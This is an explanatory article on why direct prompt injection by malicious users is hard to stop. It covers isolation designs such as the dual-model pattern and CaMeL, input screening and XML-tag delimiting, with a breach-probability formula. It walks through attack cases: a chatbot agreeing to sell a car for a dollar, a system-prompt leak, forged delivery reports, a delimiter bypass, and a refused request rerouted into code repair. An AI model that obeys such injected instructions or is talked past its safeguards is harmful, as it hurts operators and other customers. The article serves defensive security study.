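# Why malicious prompts from users remain hard to stop in applications built on language models

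## How an application passes a user's words to a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build applications by wrapping ordinary software around such a model. When a customer types a question into a box on a website, the software sends it to the model along with some instructions from the company, then returns the model's continuation as the answer. Many of these applications also hold private records, and some can issue refunds or send emails, which makes them worth attacking. The easiest way to attack one is to use the same box to type an instruction that the company never wanted the model to follow. Sometimes the model follows it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection, the wider family of such attacks, as the top risk for applications of this kind, and did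 so again in the edition released on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The model's only input is this sequence, so any rules for the model have to be part of it.

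Any information the model needs must therefore go into that sequence. The operator, the business or developer that builds the application, writes a system prompt of standing instructions, which comes before the user's message. The application may add external data, which is text it fetches from sources such as web pages, emails, files or database records. It may also offer the model tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up or take an action.

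A furniture shop might have a chatbot that answers questions about stock, looks up orders and files returns. Suppose a customer asks where her order is and whether she can still return the lamp. The application handles her message roughly as follows.

1. The application begins with the shop's system prompt, which tells the model to be polite, to keep to furniture, to offer only the discounts on the current list and to discuss only the customer's own orders.
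2. It adds a description of the two tools, one for looking up an order and one for filing a return.
3. It adds the customer's message, with a marker in front that labels it as the user's.
4. It turns all of this into tokens and runs the model. The model's output is a short piece of structured text that names the look-up tool and gives the order number.
5. The shop's own code recognises that text, runs the look-up and appends the result to the sequence.
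6. The model runs again on the longer sequence and writes the reply. When the customer answers, her new message goes on the end and the application sends the whole conversation through once more.

The model has no direct access to the order database. It produces text, and ordinary code determines what happens next. But if that code carries out every instruction in the text, the model effectively has direct access.

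In 2022, developers joined their instructions to the user's text by hand. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) showed how to make a translation service by appending the user's text to a fixed sentence that asked for a translation. The markers in step 3 are tidier, but they are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and they affect the model's behaviour only as far as training has taught it to respond to them. The model seems to have learned this imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) used probes of a model's internal activity to measure which speaker the model attributes a passage to. It found that the passage's style affects this attribution more than its label does, and that the degree of confusion predicts whether an attack will work before the model has produced any of its answer.

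### What a malicious user may want

Someone who tries to misuse the furniture shop's chatbot may want to break the shop's own rules, which would harm the shop. For example, he may want a discount he has not earned, a return after the deadline, or a screenshot of the chatbot saying something disgraceful.

A car dealer in California encountered this kind of user in December 2023. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was looking at cars on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville when he noticed that ChatGPT powered its chat window. He asked it for a computer program, and it wrote one. His screenshots spread, and other people began testing the chatbot. One of them, whom a report in the AI Incident Database names as Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The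 agreement did not bind the dealer, and Fullpath, which had supplied the chatbot, soon switched it off on that site.

Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, said that failed attempts far outnumbered the famous ones ("they were at it for hours") and that the chatbot had disclosed no confidential data. Horwitz had a product to defend, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot had often refused and insisted on talking about cars. Even though it resisted most attempts, people mocked it on the internet and it was taken down. The dealer avoided anything worse because the chatbot's promise had no legal effect. The furniture shop's chatbot, however, files returns, and a return that goes through costs the shop money even if nobody publicizes it.

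A second type of user wants other customers' addresses or order histories, or a refund on something another customer bought. In OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the standard example of a direct attack is an attacker instructing a customer-support chatbot to search private data stores and send emails. If the furniture shop's look-up tool returns any order whose number the model supplies, only the sentence in the system prompt about the customer's own orders protects the other customers.

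Attempts to read the system prompt fall between these two. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* recounts how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions soon after its launch. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that how much such a leak matters depends on what the operator wrote in the prompt. Leaking general advice on tone does little harm, but leaking passwords or customer data can do much more. Operators can prevent this by keeping such data out of the prompt.

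A user with the third aim wants text that could help him hurt people elsewhere, such as instructions for a weapon. He may try to get it through the furniture shop's chatbot because the chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, as the car dealer's did in the example of White's computer program. The rules in his way are mainly those of the company that made the model, and the shop may never learn of the attempt. This aim is harder to separate from the other two once the model has tools. Natanzi and Tang observe that a trick that yields only forbidden text in a plain chatbot can become a command to read, write, send or execute in a connected one.

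It is hard to establish how often any of this happens. OWASP collected 7,714 recorded incidents for its 2026 list and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for these applications. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten by number of incidents alone. It came first because the incident record made up only a quarter of the score, and a vote among practitioners made up the rest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but the count would look the same if most successful attacks did too little damage for anyone to record them.

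### What people call these attacks

A direct malicious prompt is an instruction that a user types to make the application do something its operator or the model's maker forbids. Much of the literature calls this direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides the instruction in external data that the model later reads. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The user here is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong. Designs that isolate external data from the model's choice of actions address this kind of attack, but they do much less against a recruiter who types a malicious prompt. A jailbreak is a direct malicious prompt aimed at the model maker's safety rules rather than the operator's rules. A user who tries to get weapon instructions from a furniture shop's chatbot is attempting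 a jailbreak, but one who tries to get a free sofa is not, because only the shop's rules forbid it.

Some sources draw these lines elsewhere, which will confuse readers who move between them. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. The next day, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with an older attack on databases. He explained the problem using a translation service in which the hostile text arrives as the user's own input, so the name first referred to what people now call direct prompt injection.

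Willison, who chose the name "prompt injection", has since resisted the way the term spread, and a 2024 post insisted that it differs from jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). By the post's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. The one-dollar car would then be a prompt injection, because the user subverted the dealer's prompt. But Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* in turn classes directly tricking a model into something embarrassing as jailbreaking. The car looks like a jailbreak on that wording, so cases like it are hard to classify even with Willison's own definitions.

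Official bodies have mostly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. In January 2024, the US standards institute NIST listed it as a form of direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *51 items tagged "promptinjection"*. An early edition of OWASP's *LLM01* treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. The 2025 text made it one form of prompt injection, and added that a direct injection can be accidental, when a user unknowingly types something that triggers unexpected behaviour in the model. In the 2026 edition, as Respan summarises it, an injection is direct when the input comes from the user or from someone with the user's access path, and jailbreaking is the subset that aims to make the model violate its safety protocols. The mention of the access path is useful because it covers a thief using a customer's account. The same edition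 calls an injection indirect when the model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw.

Some researchers use the single term "prompt injection" whether the malicious instruction comes from the user or from text written by someone else, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) do in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. This is partly justified, because a user who means no harm may unknowingly paste in a stranger's hostile text, and the instruction then arrives directly from the user. But who the attacker is matters a great deal when judging a defence, and a figure for "prompt injection" may not make that clear.

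### Why databases have a cure

The older attack in Willison's analogy is SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases. A careless website builds a command by joining fixed text to whatever the visitor typed, such as a user name. Instead of a name, an attacker types text that ends the intended command and starts another, and the database runs both. The attack is nearly thirty years old and has exposed many customer records.

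SQL injection has a complete fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the value for the gap separately, so the database treats the value as data, whatever characters it contains. In 2022 Willison hoped language models would offer a similar call, with one field for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already had two such fields, and attacks through the data field still worked. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture.

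In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database engine processes commands and data differently, and the queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, since "there is only ever 'next token'". David C describes detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions over data and highlighting the data as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it.

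David C prefers to compare the model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges manipulates into using its privileges on their behalf. An ordinary confused deputy can be fixed, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that operators should plan for it to be confused, above all by restricting what it can do.

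A model that receives everything as one sequence cannot offer the guarantee that a database does. That does not mean attacks must succeed often. Training can teach a model to treat the operator's words and the user's words differently, and probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that models form some internal estimate of who is speaking. But that estimate can be wrong, and an attacker can choose words that make it wrong. A parameterised query does not have this weakness. David C's "may never" therefore seems about the right strength, at least for models as they are built now.

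### Requests the model ought to follow

When the user is the attacker, the comparison with databases also fails for a reason that a change of architecture would not remove. A chatbot's operator wants the user's message to act as a command, whereas a website's operator never wants a user name to do so. The furniture shop built its chatbot to carry out instructions from untrusted strangers, such as "Please file a return for the lamp." IBM likewise notes that prompt injection exploits a core feature of these systems, their ability to respond to users' instructions in ordinary language.

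Suppose someone invented a model that received the system prompt, the user's message and external data through separate channels and never confused them. The invisible text in the CV would no longer work, because the model would not treat anything in a CV as an instruction. The furniture shop would know that the refund request came from the customer, but not whether to grant it. If the system prompt flatly forbade something, the model could at least recognise that a user was asking for an exception and had no authority to make one. But rules written in advance leave many cases uncovered. A customer who says that the table arrived broken may be telling the truth, and a customer who is lying can send exactly the same message.

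People can disagree about whether a model should grant a request even when they know who made it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling both for all its customers. Anthropic thought the government believed someone had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5. According to statements in Willison's *16 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*, testers gave the model insecure code and asked for a security review, which it refused. They then asked it to repair the code, which it did, and further work by hand turned the results into scripts for testing the repairs. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to appraise the government's report, thought the model had worked as intended because defenders need this kind of help. Both sides agreed on who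 had typed the request and what it said, but a marker in the token sequence could not have settled their disagreement over whether a model should grant it.

Any defence against malicious users can therefore fail in two ways, and researchers measure both. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve their goal. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against indirect attacks, in which instructions are planted in web pages or elsewhere in the model's surroundings. The attack success rate was 29 per cent for the model alone and 11 per cent with extra safeguards. Willison remarked that in application security, stopping even 99 per cent of attacks is a failing grade, because attackers look for one that works and then reuse it.

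A false refusal is a legitimate request that a defence blocks. Neither the false refusal rate nor the attack success rate is much use alone, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Honest customers usually far outnumber attackers, so a one-point change in the false refusal rate usually affects far more messages than a one-point change in the attack success rate. If the furniture shop's chatbot receives 10,000 honest messages and 20 hostile ones in a day, a new defence that cuts the attack success rate from 10 per cent to 5 stops one more attack. If the same defence wrongly refuses 1 per cent of honest messages, it turns away 100. The defence is probably not worth adding if the chatbot can only embarrass the shop, but it may be if the chatbot can reveal another customer's address.

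## Why isolating external data does not stop a malicious user

A model that may follow any instruction it reads is safer if it decides what to do before reading anything hostile. Isolation keeps external data from influencing which actions the model takes. Ordinary software controls what the model reads and when, so the design does not depend on the model reliably telling instructions from data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set a strict aim for such designs, which is that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

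These designs can work well against instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files. But the model needs a source for its task, so each design treats some text as trusted, including the user's message.

### Plan-then-execute

In plan-then-execute, the model reads the system prompt and the user's message and writes a fixed list of tool calls before the software runs any of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The plan is to read today's calendar and then send an email to John Doe's address. A stranger may have hidden an instruction in a calendar entry, but the plan is complete before the application fetches that entry, so the instruction cannot add a step or change the recipient.

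The design treats the system prompt and the user's message as trusted and everything the tools return as untrusted. It guarantees that untrusted text cannot change which tools the application calls, or in what order. The guarantee does not cover the content passed through those tools, so the hidden instruction could still rewrite the email that John Doe receives. Some tools are also so flexible that fixing the plan achieves little. An assistant with a fixed plan to find and move files can still find the wrong files and move them somewhere public.

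Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that an ordinary error, such as a missing piece of software, can also break a fixed plan if the agent (a model that uses tools to complete a task) isn't allowed to revise it. They argue that agents doing complex work must be able to replan, although replanning lets external data influence the plan again. Tests tend to miss this problem. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark for these attacks, require a change of plan or policy.

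### The dual-model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, carries messages between them. If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the controller proceeds as follows.

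1. It passes her request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email under the name VAR1.
2. It fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

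The privileged model has handled the email without reading it. Willison allows it to see the quarantined model's answer only when the controller can check that answer. If the quarantined model has to sort an email into one of five categories, for example, the controller can confirm that the answer is one of the five and pass it on. The design guarantees that no free text from an untrusted source reaches the model that can use the tools. The quarantined model may still follow a hidden instruction, but it can only write a bad summary. Willison nevertheless called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

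It also has a flaw that Willison had not noticed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, but a hostile sentence in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only the name of the variable that holds the address, so it will send the document to the attacker. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding the flaw.

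### Code-then-execute

The DeepMind researchers' own system, CaMeL, addresses the flaw by having the privileged model write its plan as a computer program. As Willison describes it, the model turns the user's request into a few lines of a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs them. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. An address that the quarantined model extracted from an email counts as untrusted because the email does. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might allow an email to go out only if the recipient is trusted. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user to approve the message.

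CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted and the fetched text as untrusted. It extends the guarantee from the choice of actions to the movement of data, so a document cannot go to an address that the policy forbids. It still cannot ensure that the contents of a permitted email are true.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites published results in which CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for the same agent undefended. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which defines the attackers it should withstand. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and its developers found that information could still leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error. Even so, CaMeL is far closer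 to the parameterised query than any defence that relies on the model's judgement.

### Permissions that come from the request

A plan describes how an agent can complete a task, and many systems add a policy that sets out what the agent may do. Xiang and colleagues write a plan as a sequence of steps p = (e₁, …, e_T), where each step is an action with its inputs and outputs. They write a policy as a function π, with π(e) = 1 when step e is allowed. In their architecture, a model produces both from the user's task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes systems in which a second model writes the policy from the user's prompt. A policy written for one task can be stricter than one that has to cover every task. For example, if an agent has to answer one email, the application can give it permission to send one email and withhold other permissions.

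In Progent, a model writes rules and ordinary code checks every tool call against them. Narisetty and colleagues ran it three times on part of the AgentDojo benchmark with a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8 per cent to 4.2 per cent. An attack they wrote with knowledge of the defence did no better, succeeding 2.6 per cent of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2 per cent to 27.1 per cent. They caution that one handwritten attack on one weak model does not prove much.

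In a strict system of this kind, the plan and the permissions depend only on the system prompt and the user's message. An attacker who controls the external data therefore cannot change either one. But this gives no protection against a malicious user, because the user's message helps determine both.

### A hostile document and a hostile customer

Suppose the furniture shop rebuilds its chatbot with code-then-execute and lets it refund goods that arrive damaged. The chatbot can fetch the short report that the delivery firm files on each delivery. For each conversation, a second model uses the customer's request to write the permissions.

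In the first run, an honest customer says her lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. Someone with access to the delivery firm's reports has hidden an instruction in the one about her lamp, telling the chatbot to send the refund to a different account.

1. The privileged model reads the system prompt and the customer's message. It writes a program that looks up the order, fetches the report, asks the quarantined model whether the report mentions damage, and, if it does, refunds the card that paid.
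2. The second model reads the same message and permits one refund, for this order, to that card.
3. The interpreter fetches the report and marks it as untrusted.
4. The quarantined model reads the report and the instruction inside it. The program accepts only "yes" or "no" as its answer.
5. If the answer is "yes", the refund goes to the customer's card.

The attacker's account number never reaches the refund tool. At worst, the quarantined model gives the wrong answer, and either the shop refunds an undamaged lamp or an honest customer has to complain to a person. Neither outcome achieves the attacker's goal.

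In the second run, the reports are harmless and the customer is the attacker. He wants store credit he is not entitled to, sent to an email address that is not on the account.

1. The privileged model reads the system prompt and his message, which contains a false story that makes the exception sound reasonable. If the model accepts the story, it writes a program that looks up the order and sends store credit to the address he gave.
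2. The second model reads the same message and permits one payment of store credit to that address.
3. The interpreter checks the program. The address came from the user, so it counts as trusted.
4. If the policy requires approval for a new address, the application asks the user, who approves.
5. The credit goes out.

The application worked as designed, running the plan as written regardless of what the delivery report contained. The quarantined model had nothing hostile to read. The human check didn't stop the attack either, because the person the application consulted was the attacker.

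The attack could still have failed at step 1, because many models would follow the system prompt and refuse to write the program. But the shop's old chatbot, which had no isolation, relied on the same refusal. The rebuilt chatbot is therefore much safer against the forged report, but only about as safe as before against the dishonest customer.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated users try to talk agents with tools into breaking rules, includes two cases with the same customer, order, product and return. In the honest case, the customer asks for the refund to go to a gift card already on file. In the hostile case, she tries over several messages to have the refund sent to an outside address in a form the shop has not approved. A defence that examined only the order records would find no difference between these cases.

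### Treating the customer as untrusted

Moving the customer's message to the untrusted side does not solve the problem. Narisetty and colleagues explain isolation through Biba's integrity model, a rule from the 1970s under which a program that has read low-integrity data may not authorise a high-integrity action. A delivery report can safely be low-integrity data because the shop never needs a report to order a refund. If the customer's message were low-integrity data too, the chatbot would lose the authority to file a return as soon as it read the request for one.

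The operator can instead set limits that no request can widen. *Trident* (2026) describes a system with three layers of permissions. An administrator writes the outermost layer, the root policy, before anyone uses the system, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the paper's example of an office assistant, the root policy caps each payment at $5,000 and allows payments only to vendors on file. A similar rule at the furniture shop, allowing refunds only to the card used for the purchase, would have stopped the hostile customer at the last step.

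That protection comes from the administrator's rule, though, and would work just as well without isolation. It is also coarser than the protection against hostile documents. *Trident* describes the root policy as too broad to enforce alone, because it has to cover every task in its domain. The two narrower layers add finer restrictions, but a model writes them from the user's request, so a hostile user can influence what they allow. An outsider who plants text in an email has no such influence and has to get past all three layers.

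### What the designers exclude

The designers of these systems acknowledge this limitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that plan-then-execute "does not prevent prompt injections contained in the user prompt". They say the dual-model and code-then-execute designs have the same weakness, whether the user is malicious or has pasted in hostile text by accident.

Several systems published in 2026 exclude malicious users from their threat models. *Trident* states, "We trust the user and the user's direct instructions". *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reruns an agent's decisions to see whether fetched content caused them, and it excludes "direct malicious user prompts". *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that "the user is not adversarial" and describes this as the standard trust model, shared by AgentDojo and CaMeL.

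Defences that operate deep in the computer also assume that the user is not the attacker. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks an agent's behaviour in the core of the operating system, where clever wording cannot disguise what a program is doing. The defence compares this behaviour with the intent captured from the user's request, which the attacker is assumed not to control. If the user asks for something harmful, the harmful action matches the intent.

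The security proof in *Trident* also relies on this assumption. It lets some information from external data reach the planning model, so that the agent can adapt its plan. Two budgets, β and σ, limit this information in bits, and a computer-checked proof shows that an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) courses of events. Ten bits in total would allow 1,024 courses, and with zero bits the attacker can change nothing. But the theorem applies "for fixed trusted inputs", which include the user's request, so someone who can rewrite the request can obtain a different set of courses.

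*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) builds the assumption into its definition of security. An agent is secure if an injection reveals to an attacker only what a reference agent working from the user's request would reveal anyway. This standard is sensible when the user is honest and the secrets are her own, but it would not suit the furniture shop. If a customer asks for someone else's address and the plan is to give it to him, the reference agent discloses it too, so the disclosure does not count as a security failure.

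The exclusions are still reasonable. A person whose assistant obeys a stranger's email has done nothing wrong and may never learn what happened, and Narisetty and colleagues consider indirect injection the harder case for agents with tools. But an operator may wrongly apply a result from one setting to another. Zhang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in their main tests on AgentDojo. *APEX* (2026), which compiles the user's task into a contract and checks each action against it, had an attack success rate of zero on five benchmarks and 0.56 per cent on a sixth. These results are impressive, but both systems trust the user's request, so a shop that expects dishonest customers can infer almost nothing from them about its own risk.

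*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "isolation" more broadly. It surveys five boundaries at which an agent can lose isolation, including the one between user and agent. In its account, a well-isolated system keeps a user's message from gaining the authority of the operator's instructions. Most of the defences it lists for this boundary are of other kinds, such as marking who has authority within the prompt, training or filtering against jailbreaks, and repairing a model that has already degraded. It calls the boundary "vulnerable under repeated adaptive pressure", meaning that attackers who keep adjusting their attempts tend to get through.

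### When the gap matters

Whether an operator should worry about a malicious user depends on what the application can do that the user cannot. Two of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine are almost opposites in this respect.

One application in the paper is an assistant for email and calendars. It has the same access as its user, so she gains nothing by attacking it. She can already read her own messages or send a rude one to a colleague without tricking anybody. Strangers have a great deal to gain, and any of them can send her an email that the assistant will read. It is reasonable to trust the user here, and the paper considers all three isolation designs for this application.

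The other is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture retailer. If product reviews are left out, its reference material comes from within the company, so hidden instructions are unlikely and the company could probably trace any that appeared. The main risk is the customer's own prompt. For this application, the paper considers designs that restrict the chatbot to a list of approved requests or remove the customer's prompt before the model writes its reply. It considers none of the three isolation designs.

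*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) makes a similar point about customer service, where most of what the model reads comes from the user. It therefore tests only direct injection, using a new benchmark of 100 attack scripts across ten common situations, such as refunds and billing disputes.

Many applications fall between these two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a booking assistant that reads hotel descriptions written by strangers and also serves users who might ask about a colleague's diary. Isolating the descriptions helps against malicious instructions in them, but not against a user's own requests. To guard against those, they recommend giving the assistant only the calendar access that its current user has, which in effect makes it like the email assistant.

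The email user gains no new data or actions by attacking her assistant, because she already has the same access it does. But she can still gain from a jailbreak, because the model behind the assistant may be able to write something that isn't in her mailbox, such as instructions for a weapon. Neither isolating external data nor limiting her access stops her from asking for them.

### Hostile text from an honest user

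Even an email assistant can receive an attack through its user's message, because people paste in error messages, paragraphs from websites and emails they do not understand. When Willison proposed the dual-model design, he wrote that the defence "isn't going to work at all" if users can be tricked into pasting untrusted content.

At the furniture shop, a customer might find a page of assembly tips, copy a passage into the chat and ask whether it applies to her bookcase. An instruction in the passage could tell the chatbot to look up her details and put them in a link that sends them to the attacker when she clicks it. She is the victim, but the privileged model receives only a message from the user that contains an instruction. Narisetty and colleagues describe the labels in this case as "wrong at the source", and every later step the system takes to keep trusted and untrusted data apart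 preserves the mistake.

A partial remedy is to distinguish the text a user types from the files she attaches. *Render Before Reading* (2026) treats any document from the user as untrusted, even one she wrote herself, because the application generally cannot verify where it came from. The defence turns the document's text into an image before passing it to the model, since models are less likely to follow instructions in images. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes labelling every value taken from an uploaded file. A policy could then keep those values out of irreversible actions, such as sending an email outside the company, unless an authorised person made an exception.

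Both proposals work because a file reaches the application separately from the typed prompt. A pasted paragraph arrives in the same string of characters as the customer's question, and the software has no record of which sentences she wrote. The shop could add a second box for quoted material, which would help careful customers, but a hostile customer could still type his story into the first box. *Render Before Reading* assumes that the typed prompt describes a harmless task.

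### Screening the first message

An application that has to trust the user's message could at least inspect it first. Tallam and Miller, of SentinelAI, observe that CaMeL assumes the first message is benign, and they propose an "initial prompt screening gateway". Their main concern is an employee tricked into submitting a crafted prompt, but the gateway would inspect a malicious user's message in the same way. It makes three checks before passing anything to the privileged model.

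It looks up the reputation of any web addresses in the message. It searches for phrases that people commonly use when trying to override a model's instructions. And it computes a statistical measure of how odd the text is, such as its perplexity. For a message of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)),

where the sum runs over all n tokens and P is a language model's next-token probability. Ordinary prose scores low and strings of apparent gibberish score high. Some automated attacks produce strings of that kind, so the check has a purpose. Tallam and Miller report that the screening takes less than five milliseconds in internal tests. They give no attack success rate or false refusal rate for it.

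The main objection is that an attacker can always change the wording. Tallam and Miller themselves write, in a later passage on other people's defences, that filters looking for fixed patterns block fewer than 30 per cent of new jailbreak strategies, because attackers soon find paraphrases or other ways of encoding the text. A list of suspicious phrases at the gateway is a filter of this type. Liang and colleagues also write that pattern filters are fast and need almost no resources, but that rewording defeats them. A trained classifier can recognise more than a fixed list can, but it also makes mistakes that an attacker can look for.

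The gateway could still be worth the five milliseconds it takes. It might catch a pasted passage that contains a link already known to be malicious, and the honest customer who pasted it would have no reason to try again with a different link. The dishonest customer asking for store credit is much harder to catch. His message contains no links or telltale phrases, and its perplexity is low because it is a complaint in ordinary English. A message from an honest customer who mixes two languages could easily have higher perplexity.

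## Marking the user's text as data with XML tags

The application wraps whatever the user types in XML tags and tells the model to treat the tagged text as material to work on, not as instructions to follow. Unlike a gateway that inspects the customer's messages, tagging doesn't require deciding which ones look suspicious. It adds a few tokens to the prompt and requires no second model or retraining.

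The markers are often tags from XML, a notation for labelling stretches of text. A name in angle brackets opens a stretch, and the same tag with a slash before the name closes it. Other delimiters, such as rows of hash signs or triple quotation marks, can also be used.

### Building a tagged prompt

Suppose the furniture shop publishes its customers' reviews in English and Spanish, and uses a language model to translate them. A malicious customer could put an instruction in his review that makes the Spanish version mean something quite different from the English one. To prevent this, the shop can build its prompt in five steps.

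1. The developer writes a template, which is a fixed request for a Spanish translation with a slot after it for the review.
2. She puts an opening tag before the slot and a closing tag after it.
3. She adds an instruction that the text between the tags is a review, and that the model should translate any orders it finds there without following them.
4. The software escapes each review before putting it in the slot. Without this step, a customer could type the closing tag himself, and the rest of his text would seem to lie outside the tags, where the shop's own words are. Escaping replaces each angle bracket with a short code that stands for the bracket but cannot form a tag.
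5. For each request, the software makes up a new tag name from random letters and digits. A customer who does not know the name cannot type the closing tag.

Schulhoff, in *XML Tagging*, a lesson on the site Learn Prompting, calls the method "very robust" when developers implement it properly, especially with escaping, but concedes that it is "still susceptible to hacking". The lesson gives no measurements for either claim. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends putting a random sequence around each piece of untrusted data, long enough that an attacker cannot guess it, and advises against relying on fixed symbols. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete remedy, but writes that XML tags around outside content "can help". He counts them among measures that make attacks harder, and tells readers to beware of any product that claims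 to stop attacks altogether.

However, random tags can leak. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* describes a variant that puts the tags around the operator's instructions and tells the model to obey only what is inside them. Each tag name ends in a random string that lasts for one session. If the model uses a tag in its answer, it reveals the string, and the user can then put their own instructions inside a tag that the model has been told to obey. AWS suggests that this could make the attack more effective than it would be without the random string. Its solution is to wrap all the instructions in a single pair of tags named only by the random string, which stopped the model from revealing the string in AWS's tests.

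### An attack that leaves the tags alone

*Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) responds to an online course that Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng made in partnership with OpenAI. The course taught that a model would summarise the text between delimiters even if that text told it to do something else. The course's own example worked when Willison tried it, but he then wrote an input that defeated the defence.

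The obvious attack is to type the delimiter, and Willison described two obvious defenses, stripping delimiters from the input or making them random. Neither would have stopped his successful attack, because it contained no delimiters. His text made it look as if the summary was already finished, and the model moved on to the next task in the user's text.

One successful attack on a 2023 model is not enough to estimate how often such attacks work, but Willison's argument does not depend on that example. Tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and the probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that a passage's style can outweigh them.

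An attacker can forge a tag, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for the operator's, or get the model to disregard the existing tags. Escaping the user's text and using random tags prevent only forgery.

### The chance of a breach

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) put both failures into one formula in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*. Their defence, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, picks a separator at random for each request from a list of n separators. Each separator consists of an opening and a closing marker. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works and has the whole list, but does not know which separator the application has picked for the current request.

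The attacker has to guess. He guesses correctly with probability 1/n, and the formula assumes that his attack then always succeeds. He guesses wrongly with probability (n − 1)/n, and his attack then succeeds with probability p, averaged over all the separators. The chance of a breach on one attempt is therefore

P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · p.

With 100 separators and a p of 5 per cent, this gives

P = 1/100 + (99/100) × 0.05 = 0.01 + 0.0495 = 0.0595,

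or 5.95 per cent. Rearranging the formula shows what more separators can achieve:

P = p + (1 − p)/n.

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change, so the chance of a breach never falls below p, however long the list is. If p is 5 per cent, the chance is 14.5 per cent with ten separators, 5.095 per cent with a thousand and 5.0001 per cent with a million.

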